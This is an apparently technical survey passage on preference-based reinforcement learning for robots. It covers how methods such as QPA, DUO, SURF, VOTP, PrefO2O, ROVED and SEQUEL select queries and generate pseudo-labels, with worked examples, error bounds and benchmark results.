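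However, Feng and colleagues point out that many trajectories look different but have similar value, so a program that selects varied states may ask about "the many diverse bad trajectories". The comparison between E and F is an example. The opposite problem arises with the robot arm and the glass. A VAE may place a touch and a near miss in the same cluster, and the program would then never compare them.

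Like SARA, *CLARIFY* (2025) trains its latent space on people's answers. Segments that people clearly distinguish end up far apart in that space, which helps a program select pairs that are easy to judge.

### When a better reward model does not improve the policy

Elaborate selection rules have often done little better than choosing pairs at random. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest that a query can make the reward model more accurate overall without improving the policy, because the correction concerns behaviour that the policy no longer produces. In their example, a robot is trying to grasp blocks, but the program asks a person about clips in which the robot might hurt someone, and the answer doesn't help the robot grasp them.

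They first looked for this problem in a small navigation task. An agent had to travel from (1, 1) to (10, 10) as fast as possible, moving at most one unit in each direction per step. A scripted teacher answered eight queries, one at a time, about five-step segments. Segments chosen at random or by ensemble disagreement typically lay outside the area that the current policy was visiting. The agent learned much faster when the program chose recent segments instead.

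The same pattern appeared on Walker and Cheetah. Segments that PEBBLE selected by disagreement had low log-probabilities under the current policy. Restricting the choice to recent segments, with no other change to PEBBLE, raised both the log-probabilities and the agent's final performance.

A short calculation shows why errors on visited states matter most. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that policy $\pi$ visits, let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error over that distribution, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which gives less weight to later rewards. The algorithm also estimates the total future reward of each action, and it makes an average error of $\alpha$ in doing so. The overall error in the estimated values then satisfies

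$$\text{value error under } d^\pi \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting in these experiments, the right-hand side is $100\epsilon + \alpha$. A reward error of 0.01 at every visited step could therefore grow to an error of 1.0 in value. Errors on states that the policy never visits do not appear in the bound. Hu and colleagues present this as intuition for their method, but the bound only concerns how well the algorithm evaluates the current policy. Improving a policy also requires knowing whether actions it rarely takes would be better.

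QPA (query-policy alignment) drops the ensemble and picks segments at random from the most recent trajectories. For most tasks it keeps the last 10, while PEBBLE selects from the last 100. Episodes in the DeepMind Control Suite normally last 1,000 steps, so 10 trajectories cover 10,000 steps. For Walker, the program sends a batch every 20,000 steps, so every segment in a batch was collected after the previous batch.

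The table shows the average final score over five runs, with a scripted teacher answering the queries. The last column gives the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
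| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Arm, unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |

QPA led on every task, but recent queries don't account for all of its lead. QPA also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience, and it cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each answered pair to enlarge the training set. Results also varied widely between runs. On the door task, the standard deviation was about 38 percentage points for all three methods, so QPA's six-point lead over PEBBLE is weak evidence that it is better. On the humanoid task, 5,000 answers were far too few for any of the methods.

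Tests that changed only the query rule give more direct evidence. Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the agent's whole history, in case older clips contained useful behaviour, and performance fell. They conclude that old clips show high-reward behaviour only by chance, and that when queries are limited, they are better used to guide the current policy.

In one test with human teachers, two people gave 100 answers about Cheetah clips, and QPA again learned more than PEBBLE. An agent taught by a scripted teacher sometimes rolled over, while the one taught by people moved more naturally. The scripted teacher counted only forward speed, so it preferred a robot lying down but drifting forwards to one standing still, which a person would usually prefer.

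The problem with disagreement also arises in offline training, where the program has a fixed dataset and the agent cannot try anything new. *OPRIDE* (2026) criticises disagreement-based selection in this setting as an inefficient way to find the best policy. QPA's remedy does not carry over directly, because "recent" has no useful meaning in a fixed dataset.

Even an agent that collects its own experience may benefit from asking about some older clips. PEBBLE and QPA both reuse old experience, rescored by the latest reward model. If that model overrates the hopping in clip C, the policy may start hopping again. One question about C could prevent this, whereas a program that selects only recent segments would correct the mistake only after the robot had returned to hopping. The experiments suggest that such cases are too rare on these tasks to justify using a fifth of the questions on randomly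 chosen old clips, but a rule that picks a few old clips carefully might still help.

### DUO: all three properties in sequence

DUO, the method of Feng and colleagues, applies relevance first, then uncertainty, then diversity. Its name stands for "diverse, uncertain, on-policy".

The program first computes $O(\tau)$ for every trajectory in the store. It subtracts the average score, divides by the standard deviation and sets any negative result to zero. It then draws trajectories with probability proportional to the result, so it never draws one with a below-average score. If each of the six clips stood for a whole trajectory, the average log-probability would be −50. A and B are 45 and 35 above it, C and D are each 10 above it, and E and F are below it. The program would draw A 45% of the time, B 35%, and C and D 10% each. Unlike a cut-off by age, this rule can select an old trajectory that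 still resembles the policy's behavior.

The program then cuts random segments from the trajectories it has drawn and pairs them up. It discards any pair for which all the reward networks favour the same segment, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction:

$$\max_i P_i - \min_i P_i.$$

Feng and colleagues prefer this gap to the variance because it suits a small ensemble like theirs, which has three networks. The program would discard the pair A and B, since all three networks rate B higher. C and D have the largest gap, 0.85. A and C have a gap of only 0.61, but the program would draw them together 4.5 times as often as C and D. DUO would therefore often present a comparison between hopping and the robot's present walk, which none of the single scores selected.

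The filter can also remove useful queries. For example, the program discards a pair with predictions of 0.51, 0.90 and 0.95 because all three are above 0.5, even though they differ considerably.

For diversity, DUO uses the reward model in place of a VAE. It describes each query by the difference in predicted reward between the two segments at every step:

$$\Delta \hat r = \big(\hat r(s^1_1, a^1_1) - \hat r(s^0_1, a^0_1),\; \ldots,\; \hat r(s^1_H, a^1_H) - \hat r(s^0_H, a^0_H)\big).$$

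For segments of three steps, the differences might be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for one query, (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) for another and (1.5, 0, 0) for a third. All three add up to 1.5, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same answer to each. K-means would group the first two together, because their differences are spread fairly evenly over the steps, and would probably separate the third, because its difference comes entirely from the first step. The program sends the query closest to the centre of each cluster. It chooses the number of clusters by the *elbow method*, which stops adding clusters once another one barely reduces the distances to the centres.

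This avoids asking about many kinds of failure when the reward model scores them all alike, because the comparisons between them then lie close together. But the vectors reflect only what the reward model has already learned to score. If it has never learned that touching a glass matters, a touch and a near miss will produce almost the same vector. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that reward differences can ignore some features of a trajectory.

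DUO was compared with PEBBLE, SURF, QPA and two other methods built on PEBBLE, using a scripted teacher and five runs per task. With 200 answers each for Walker and Cheetah and 1,000 for Quadruped, DUO reached the highest final score on all but Cheetah, where QPA was slightly ahead. On Quadruped, it came close to an agent trained on the true reward. It also led on three of four robot-arm tasks, with budgets from 400 answers for opening a window to 10,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. On the fourth, opening a door, all the methods ended at about the same level, but DUO needed about 2,760 answers while the others used almost their whole budget.

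DUO had an advantage in the timing of its queries as well as their quality. Its clustering step makes each batch smaller, so the same number of answers is spread over more of training, and more of them concern the later, better policy. When Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similar schedule on Quadruped, all of them improved, but DUO remained ahead. Removing any one of DUO's three components made it worse, so relevance does not account for the whole gain.

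The tests also included the faulty scripted teachers from the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. On Quadruped, DUO beat every other method with each of these teachers, except that QPA did slightly better with the teacher that sometimes gives the wrong answer. The same happened on Walker. This may be because a wrong answer does more damage when the program has picked the query for its uncertainty, since few other answers contradict it, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

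The human evidence is limited to one person, already familiar with the task, who answered 150 queries for DUO and 150 for PEBBLE to teach Quadruped to stand and wave its right hind leg. After training, the DUO agent succeeded in all ten trials, while the PEBBLE agent hardly stood up. A simulated robot had previously learned to wave a leg through PEBBLE with no more than 200 answers, so PEBBLE's failure here may be partly due to chance or to the particular person.

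### PoLiCER: when recent behaviour is too narrow

A policy that receives feedback only on its own recent behaviour may settle into a narrow range of movements. Hu and colleagues saw a mild form of this with QPA, where keeping only the last five trajectories did not always help, perhaps because segments from such a small pool tend to look alike.

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) take the risk more seriously in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PoLiCER, selects queries by their likelihood under the current policy, much as DUO's first step does. They warn that this alone gives overly local guidance. The reward model fits the early answers too closely, and the *critic*, the network that estimates each action's future reward, overestimates some actions. The policy then chooses those actions more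 often and produces more clips of the same kind, which leads to more queries about similar clips.

PoLiCER breaks this cycle by resetting networks during training, replacing their learned weights with fresh ones. The networks can then learn again from the stored data without the effects of early training on only a few answers. PoLiCER monitors the critic's outputs to decide when to reset the reward model and the critic that depends on it. Heo and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks. Because the reset changes training rather than query selection, that result does not show how much of the improvement comes from choosing better queries.

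### Behaviour that the pool does not contain

*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) widens the pool itself by sending the agent into rarely visited regions close to its current behaviour, and then mixes familiar and unfamiliar trajectories in the queries. This seems to conflict with the finding that drawing queries from QPA's whole history made QPA worse. The reason may be that QPA's extra queries drew on everything the agent had done, including behaviour it had abandoned, while these unfamiliar clips show new behaviour that the policy could soon adopt.

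Using several policies can also produce more varied clips than using one. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies to behave differently from one another and draws its candidate queries from the recent trajectories of each. *DAPPER* (2025) also compares trajectories from different policies, so that the two clips in a pair are easier to tell apart. Both approaches need extra training and time in the environment, which is harder to get on a real robot than in a simulator.

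All of these methods require an agent to perform a movement before a person can judge it. None of the six clips shows a long stride, so a person's choices among the 15 pairs could not show that they prefer long strides to quick ones.

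## Giving labels to pairs that no person has judged

Even after a person has judged 100 pairs of an agent's stored clips, nearly all the possible pairs remain unjudged. These pairs require no extra human time, since the agent has already performed the movements. *Semi-supervised reward learning* trains the reward model on a few pairs with human answers and many unjudged pairs with labels that a program infers.

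The approach assumes that when the reward model strongly favours one segment of an unjudged pair, a person would usually favour it too. It also assumes that a small change to a segment, such as trimming a few steps, leaves the preference unchanged. *SURF* makes both assumptions, and later work often uses it as a baseline.

### SURF: confident labels and cropped clips

SURF keeps PEBBLE's way of training the policy but changes how the reward model learns. It draws unjudged pairs at random from the agent's stored experience, using 100 pairs per human answer if the total budget is below 1,000 answers and 10 otherwise. For each pair, the current reward model estimates the probability $P$ that a person would prefer the first segment. The pseudo-label $\hat y$ is 1 if $P$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

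Labels from unsure predictions would often be wrong, so the program uses a label only if the favoured segment's probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Write $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss on one pair, $\mathcal D$ for the judged pairs and $\mathcal D_u$ for the unjudged ones. The reward model minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\ell(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb E_{\mathcal D_u}\Big[\ell(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \hat y)\cdot \mathbb 1\big[\max(P,\, 1-P) > \tau\big]\Big].$$

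The term $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in SURF's main experiments, and the threshold is 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task.

Suppose the reward model scores three unjudged pairs as follows, and the threshold is 0.99:

| Pair | Total rewards | Favoured segment | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 and 10.5 | First | 0.818 | Discarded |
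| 2 | 14.0 and 8.0 | First | 0.998 | Labelled "first is better" |
| 3 | 9.0 and 12.5 | Second | 0.971 | Discarded |

Only the second pair enters the training data. With a threshold of 0.95, the third would have entered too, and with 0.999, none of the three would have.

A threshold of 0.99 requires a gap of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ between the two total rewards. SURF's reward model scores each step between −1 and 1, and its unjudged segments last 60 steps, so the average gap per step needs to be only 0.077, less than 4% of the available range.

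A label that passes also has little effect if the program trains on the same pair. The second pair adds only $-\ln 0.998 \approx 0.002$ to the loss, because the model already predicts the label almost perfectly. To increase the effect, SURF first shortens the segments, a step called *temporal cropping*. The program picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, cuts a stretch of that length from each segment at its own random starting point, and keeps the label. If the totals of the two cropped segments differ by only 2.0, the loss is 0.127, and the update trains the model to score the cropped segments consistently with the full ones. Both crops must have the same length, because otherwise the longer one could get a larger total just from its extra steps. The program crops judged pairs in the same way.

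Cropping can violate the second assumption. Suppose a 60-step clip shows a robot arm touching a glass during the last five steps, and a person rejects it for that reason. If every permitted length and starting point is equally likely, about half of the crops leave out the touch entirely. The reward model then learns from these crops that a harmless reach is worse than the other clip. The assumption is much safer for a steady gait, where any 50 steps look much like any other 50.

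### What SURF achieved in 2022

SURF's results are old now, but they show why people took up the idea. In tests with a scripted teacher and five runs per task, SURF improved on PEBBLE in all six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and all three locomotion tasks. On the window-opening task, it matched an agent trained on the true reward using 400 queries, while PEBBLE needed 2,500, according to its own paper.

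On Walker with 100 queries, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE's results, and using both improved them most. Multiplying the states by a random factor also helped, though less than cropping, but adding random noise to them made the results worse. Changing the threshold had fairly little effect on SURF's results, except that 0.95 did worse than the higher values. SURF also did slightly worse when each batch contained seven unjudged pairs for every judged pair instead of the usual four, possibly because the reward model overfitted to its own labels.

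SURF has done less well in later comparisons, including the tests by Hu and colleagues, where it scored below PEBBLE on several tasks.

### A reward model that teaches itself its own mistake

The delivery robot from earlier shows how the first assumption can fail. In every judged pair, the slower pass also left more room for the pedestrian. The person cares only about distance, but the reward model attributes nearly all of the preference to slowness, which explains the answers just as well. The robot then records a slow pass at 0.5 metres and a quick pass at 1.5 metres. The person would prefer the quick pass, but three reward networks give the slow pass a 0.996, 0.994 and 0.997 probability of winning.

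The pair clears the threshold, and the program labels the slow, close pass as better. Training on this label raises the reward for slowness and lowers the reward for distance, so the model will be more confident about the next such pair. Researchers call this *confirmation bias*. *DualFete* (2025), a paper on a method for labelling medical images, describes it as a cycle in which a model grows more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct. A person is less likely to correct this label because SURF chooses human queries on which the networks disagree, and the networks agree about this pair.

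*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this happens in practice. It tests several methods, using only 10 judged pairs plus 10,000 unjudged pairs for locomotion or 50,000 for robot-arm tasks, all from fixed datasets. VOTP is the paper's own method. In the table, "all correct" means that a scripted teacher labelled the unjudged pairs. Locomotion scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and the last row shows success rates.

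| Task | 10 judged pairs only | SURF | VOTP | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, practice data | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 | 101.9 |
| Walker, practice data | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Walker, with expert data | 103.4 | 103.2 | 108.1 | 109.6 |
| Four robot-arm tasks, average | 31.0% | 51.0% | 67.6% | 80.1% |

Adding SURF's pseudo-labels doubled the score on one Walker dataset and raised success on the arm tasks by 20 percentage points, but it lowered the scores on both Hopper datasets. Luu and colleagues think the likely cause is confirmation bias in a reward model trained on too few answers. The scores are consistent with that explanation but cannot confirm it. The largest drop was on the only dataset in the table where people, rather than a script, had labelled the judged pairs.

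### What thresholds and ensembles can do

Pseudo-labels need some filter. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), a paper on reward models for language models, warns that training on every pseudo-label without a confidence threshold yields a model no better than the first one. But a threshold only removes predictions with low confidence. It works well if the model's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that predictions made with 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time.

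Checking the model's error rate takes more judged pairs than these methods usually have. Even if the model predicted 10 out of 10 judged pairs correctly, its error rate could still plausibly be 25%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the model would have to predict about 300 judged pairs without a mistake, all of them pairs it had not trained on.

An ensemble adds a second filter. In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) keep a pseudo-label only if the average prediction of three reward networks is confident and the predictions vary little. This removes pairs on which one network is confident by accident, but not the delivery robot's wrong label, because all three networks learned from the same answers and made the same mistake. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) filters new labels for a robot's past actions by whether successive versions of its policy agree on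 them, and it also acknowledges that agreement does not guarantee correctness.

Liu and colleagues also give a bound on the damage. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, and no pair can add more than $\Omega$ to the loss. Each wrong label changes its pair's loss by at most $\Omega$, so the average loss under the pseudo-labels, $\hat{\mathcal L}_u$, and the average loss under the true labels, $\hat{\mathcal L}'_u$, satisfy

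$$\left|\hat{\mathcal L}_u - \hat{\mathcal L}'_u\right| \le \eta\,\Omega.$$

Adding unjudged pairs reduces the random error from a small sample but does not reduce $\eta$. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, for pairs of language-model answers, the mismatch need not disappear as the number of pairs grows if the errors are systematic. With 10 human answers and 10,000 pseudo-labels, an error rate of 5% means 500 wrong labels.

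Stricter filters lower $\eta$, but Liu and colleagues warn that they also leave fewer pairs and a narrower range of behaviour, which can make the reward model less accurate. The remaining pairs tend to be easy ones, such as walking versus lying still, so the model learns little from their labels.

*PerSPL* (2026) restarts the reward model from random weights in each round of pseudo-labelling and calibrates its confidence only on comparisons that people have judged. Restarting removes what the old weights learned from wrong labels, but the old model has already labelled the pairs for the next round, so the new model can learn the old model's mistakes from those labels.

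### Copying labels from similar clips

Labels can also come from something other than the reward model. VOTP, the method of Luu and colleagues, encodes each clip with a network pretrained on a large collection of videos of everyday human activities. It then matches the judged and unjudged clips by *optimal transport*, which finds the way to move mass from one collection to another with the lowest total penalty. Each judged clip sends out an equal amount of mass, each unjudged clip receives an equal amount, and the penalty for moving mass between two clips grows with their distance in the latent space.

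For example, suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and clips C and D are unjudged. Each clip sends or receives half of the total mass. The cheapest plan sends 0.4 from A to C and 0.1 from A to D, and 0.1 from B to C and 0.4 from B to D. So C mostly resembles A, and D mostly resembles B. The score for "C is better than D" is the strength of that matching minus the strength of the opposite one:

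$$0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15.$$

The largest possible value is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the normalised score is 0.6. VOTP adds these scores over all the judged pairs and keeps a label only if the total is far enough from zero.

Replacing the transport step with copying the label of the most similar judged pair gave worse policies. Raising the threshold generally helped, but on one Hopper dataset the highest setting left too few labels and the score fell slightly.

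A real robot arm learned to lift a banana using 5 human answers and 2,000 unjudged pairs, and to open a drawer using 10 human answers and 3,000 unjudged pairs. It lifted the banana in 8 of 10 attempts and opened the drawer in 7 of 10, compared with 5 of 10 on each task when trained on the human answers alone. Ten attempts per task is a small test, but few other results in this area involve both real people and a real robot.

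VOTP's labels depend on how similar the video encoder's representations are, not on the reward model's current predictions, so the cycle of self-confirmation cannot start in the same way. But VOTP could mislabel a video of a touched glass if the encoder places it close to a video of a near miss.

### PrefO2O: carrying labels to a new task

VOTP still needs a few human answers for every task. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead reuses answers from earlier tasks. People judge 100 pairs for each earlier task and none for the new one.

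Different robots have different numbers of joints, so each task has its own small input network that converts states and actions to a common size. A shared encoder then turns each segment into a latent vector. Next, the program subtracts the vectors of the two segments in a pair:

$$\Delta z = z_A - z_B.$$

A VAE encodes this difference as a point $e$. The design assumes that a contrast such as "A approached the object more directly than B" is more likely to recur in another task than either movement itself.

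During training on the old tasks, the usual VAE objective keeps the space of these points smooth. A second loss gives the points from each task similar means and spreads, so that their positions do not simply reveal their task. A small classifier must also predict the human answer from $e$, which makes the encoder keep the information that decides preferences. The program trains a reward model on the segment encodings at the same time.

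When the agent starts the new task, the program freezes the VAE and encodes pairs of the agent's recent clips. It matches these new pairs to the old judged pairs with a variant of optimal transport called Gromov–Wasserstein. This compares the distances inside each collection. If $x_i$ are the old pairs, $y_j$ the new ones, and $T_{ij}$ the mass sent from $x_i$ to $y_j$, the plan minimises

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|\, d(x_i, x_{i'}) - d(y_j, y_{j'}) \,\big|^2 \; T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}.$$

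Two old pairs that lie close together should therefore match two new pairs that also lie close together, even if the whole collection has shifted.

This cost does not determine the direction of the labels. If the two clips in every new pair swapped places, every $\Delta z$ would change sign and every correct label would reverse. But if the VAE maps opposite differences to opposite points, the distances among the new pairs would stay the same, and every possible match would have the same cost as before. Something else must determine the direction, perhaps the starting point of the calculation or an asymmetry in the learned space. The labels were accurate in the experiments, so the direction seems to come out right in practice.

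Each new pair gets its label from a weighted vote of the old pairs matched to it. The program then weights the label by the winning share of the vote times $\exp(-D/\bar D)$, where $D$ is the VAE's error in reconstructing the new pair's $\Delta z$ and $\bar D$ is its average error on the old pairs. Suppose 70% of the vote is for "A is better". If the reconstruction error equals the old average, the label's weight is $0.7 \times 0.37 = 0.26$. If the error is three times the average, the weight falls to $0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.035$, and the label has almost no effect.

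The program also controls which pairs get labels. At first, only 20% of each batch comes from pairs that the VAE reconstructs poorly, and this share rises as the agent learns. Early updates therefore rely mostly on pairs that resemble the old data.

### How far the transferred labels can be trusted

Wang and colleagues tested PrefO2O on seven simulated arm tasks and one walking task, with five runs each. By default, each new task drew on two or three old ones. PrefO2O beat all three competing methods, including one that received 100 human answers about the new task. It also matched or exceeded agents trained with scripted answers to the new task, and some trained on the task's true reward. Better labels cannot explain that last result, but it may be because PrefO2O starts with a reward model and an encoder already trained on similar tasks, while the other agents start from nothing.

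When the old tasks used a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and picked up and placed an object in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions, succeeded in 2 of 10 stacking trials and 1 of 10 pick-and-place trials.

People judged the pairs from the old tasks, but the new labels were checked against those of a scripted teacher. The reported accuracy therefore measures agreement with the benchmark's reward, and those people might have judged the new task's pairs differently.

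PrefO2O assumes that the old and new tasks are related. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transferring preferences that depend on a kind of behaviour absent from every old task remains an open problem. There is some sign of this difficulty in the walking experiment, where the old tasks were standing and running, and neither shows a walk. Removing the weights or the controlled sampling had little effect on closing a drawer or a window, but a larger effect on walking and stacking cubes.

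The weights protect less against wrong labels when a new pair resembles old ones but people would judge it differently. Suppose people preferred quick, direct reaches in every old task, and the new task is to carry a full cup of coffee. A quick carry and a slow one may differ in the same way as many old pairs. The vote would then be nearly unanimous and the reconstruction error small, so the label "quick is better" would get a high weight.

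### ROVED: asking only about the doubtful pairs

All these methods decide which labels to trust without checking any of them with a person. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROVED, which instead uses its query budget to check the labels in doubt. ROVED labels clips with a *vision-language embedding*, a model that maps images and sentences into one latent space. Each frame's score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its image and a task description such as "open the door". The clip with the higher total score gets the label "better".

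These labels are cheap but crude, so ROVED compares each one with the reward model's prediction. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the embedding's label. When the label picks a winner, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two reduces to $-\ln p$, and two thresholds divide the pairs into three groups. The upper threshold is $3 \ln 10 = 6.9$, while the lower one changes during training. With a lower threshold of 2.0, for example:

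| Probability $p$ | $-\ln p$ | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5 | The program keeps it |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | The pair may go to the oracle |
| 0.0005 | 7.6 | The program reverses it |

Every 3,000 steps, the program labels 128 new pairs and sends at most 32 uncertain ones to the *oracle*, the trusted source of answers. It uses the answers to train the reward model and two small networks added to the embedding, which improves later labels.

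The delivery robot's problem can recur in the third row. With an upper threshold of 6.9, the program reverses a label when the reward model is more than 99.9% confident in the opposite answer, the confidence SURF requires at its strictest setting. If the embedding is right and the reward model is confidently wrong, the program discards the correct label without asking anyone.

On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED generally matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle answers, and with 80% fewer on the drawer-opening task. With equal numbers of answers, it beat SURF on every task. ROVED performed worse with random queries than with targeted ones. An embedding adapted to one task also helped on a related one, where ROVED needed 75% to 90% fewer answers than PEBBLE.

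There is no sign that a person gave any of these answers. Ghosh and colleagues define the oracle as "a human or a VLM" (a large vision-language model that can answer questions about images), but they describe no human annotators and do not say what the oracle was in their main experiments. In a separate test on a few tasks, the oracle was Google's Gemini-Pro-1.5, and ROVED needed half as many answers from it as a method that used it for every label.

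The main experiments probably used a scripted teacher, given how many answers they required. In one comparison, PEBBLE used 25,000 answers, which would take a person about 28 hours at four seconds each, and the results average five runs. ROVED reached the same performance with 2,500 answers after transfer from a related task, but those would still take a person nearly three hours per run.

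## Making new pairs by interpolating between judged ones

Pseudo-labelling only labels segments that an agent has performed. SEQUEL also creates new ones. Marta and colleagues start from a pair that a person has judged, use a VAE to make each segment slightly more like the other, and give the new pair the old pair's label. Someone who prefers segment A to segment B would probably still prefer A after each had moved 10% of the way towards the other.

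Under this rule, the delivery robot's original passing distances of 1.5 and 0.5 metres each move 10% of the way towards the other, giving 1.4 and 0.6 metres for the synthetic pair.

The label on the new pair comes from a human answer about two very similar clips, not from the reward model's prediction. The reward model's confident mistakes therefore don't directly become labels, though they can still affect which pairs the program keeps. *SURF* also reuses human labels when it crops clips, but a cropped clip shows part of a real movement, while an interpolated clip may show one that never happened.

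### From one judged pair to several

The steps and formulas below are a reconstruction from the authors' short descriptions of SEQUEL, so details may differ from their implementation.

1. Train a VAE on trajectory segments, with both states and actions as input.
2. Take a judged pair in which the person preferred $A$ to $B$, and encode both segments as $z_A$ and $z_B$.
3. Choose a small step $\alpha$ and move each point that fraction of the way towards the other:
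$$z'_A = (1-\alpha)\,z_A + \alpha\,z_B, \qquad z'_B = (1-\alpha)\,z_B + \alpha\,z_A.$$
4. Decode both points into new segments $A'$ and $B'$.
5. Label the pair "$A'$ is better".
6. Score both segments with the current reward model, and discard the pair if the predicted preference is too uncertain.

Subtracting the two formulas shows how much of the original contrast is left:

$$z'_A - z'_B = (1 - 2\alpha)(z_A - z_B).$$

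Both points move toward each other, so a 10% step by each removes 20% of the difference between them. The table shows the effect on a pair whose total rewards differ by 2.0, assuming reward is a linear function of the latent vector.

| Step $\alpha$ | Latent difference left | Reward margin | Probability of preferring $A'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.858 |
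| 0.10 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.832 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0 | 0.500 |

With a linear reward, the two new segments keep the original order at any step below 0.5. At 0.5 they are identical, and beyond that they swap places, so the copied label would be backwards. The program can get several labelled pairs from one human answer by using several step sizes on the same pair.

Marta and colleagues describe SEQUEL as avoiding excessive uncertainty in the preferences predicted from the reward estimates. The last step, the filter, could do this by rejecting pairs on which several reward networks disagree, or pairs whose predicted probability is close to 0.5. The second rule would also limit the step size, because larger steps bring the two segments closer together and push the prediction towards 0.5.

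### How confident the copied label should be

Even when interpolation doesn't change which segment is better, copying the labels overstates how often people would choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that in 100 judged pairs with a reward margin of 2.0 each, people will choose the better segment in about 88. If the program then takes a 10% step in each pair and copies the labels, about 88 of the new labels will also favour the better segment. But the new pairs have a margin of only 1.6, so people would choose the better segment in about 83.

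A reward model trained only on the new pairs would therefore predict a margin of 2.0 where the true margin is 1.6, stretching every difference in reward by a factor of $1/0.8 = 1.25$. Stretching all rewards equally does not change which policy is best, and many programs rescale the reward anyway. The distortion matters more when a program uses the model's confidence to accept pseudo-labels. A 99% prediction from this model would correspond to a true probability of about 97.5%, so the program would accept two and a half times as many wrong labels as its threshold implies. Training on the original pairs as well reduces the distortion.

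*Mixup*, a technique from image classification, avoids hard labels of this kind. *Continuous Transition* (2020) describes it as creating a training example by interpolating between two existing ones and interpolating their targets in the same proportion. For preferences, the pair $(A, B)$ has the label 1, and the reversed pair $(B, A)$ has the label 0. Mixing 90% of the first with 10% of the second gives the latent points $z'_A$ and $z'_B$ above, with a label of 0.9 instead of 1. At a step of 0.5, the label becomes 0.5, which is right for two identical segments.

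Mixup's labels are, on average, somewhat too close to 0.5. In the example, 88.1% of the new pairs would get the label 0.9 and the other 11.9% would get 0.1, for an average of 0.805, when the correct value is 0.832. A model fitted to these labels would predict a margin of 1.42, and one fitted to the copied labels would predict 2.0. The true margin is 1.6, so Mixup's error is less than half as large in this case, and its labels take almost no computation.

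Copying also multiplies human mistakes. If a person gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the program copies each answer to nine new pairs, the training set has 1,000 labels with 100 errors. The error rate is still 10%, but each wrong answer appears ten times in nearly the same place in the latent space. If the person had given ten separate answers about similar clips, nine would probably be correct and outweigh the mistake.

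### Why the preference might carry over

Whether copying a label is justified depends on the decoder, how reward changes between $A$ and $B$, and the step size. Let $f(t)$ be the true total reward of the segment that lies a fraction $t$ of the way from $A$ to $B$. Then $f(0)$ is the reward of $A$, $f(1)$ is the reward of $B$, and the original margin is $m = f(0) - f(1)$. The copied label is right if $f(\alpha) > f(1-\alpha)$.

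**The decoder has to be faithful.** The decoded movement must have about the same total reward as the movement the latent point is meant to represent. A VAE can get this wrong even without interpolation, for instance by decoding the gripper's near miss as a touch. Suppose such errors change each segment's total reward by at most $e$.

**Reward has to change gradually along the line.** Suppose that moving a fraction $t$ of the way from $A$ to $B$, starting anywhere on the line, changes the reward by at most $Lt$. The constant $L$ is the steepest rate of change. It is at least $m$, because the reward falls by $m$ over the whole line, and it equals $m$ if reward is linear.

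**The step has to be small.** In the worst case, the winner loses $\alpha L$ and the loser gains $\alpha L$, and the decoder's errors make both changes worse. The new margin is then at least

$$m - 2\alpha L - 2e.$$

If this bound is above zero, the label is right. With a margin of 2.0, a steepest rate of 4.0, a step of 0.1 and decoder errors of up to 0.3, the new margin is at least $2.0 - 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.6$, so the order holds. With an original margin of 1.0 and the other values unchanged, the bound is $-0.4$, so the order may change. Clips with a small original margin are the most likely to swap.

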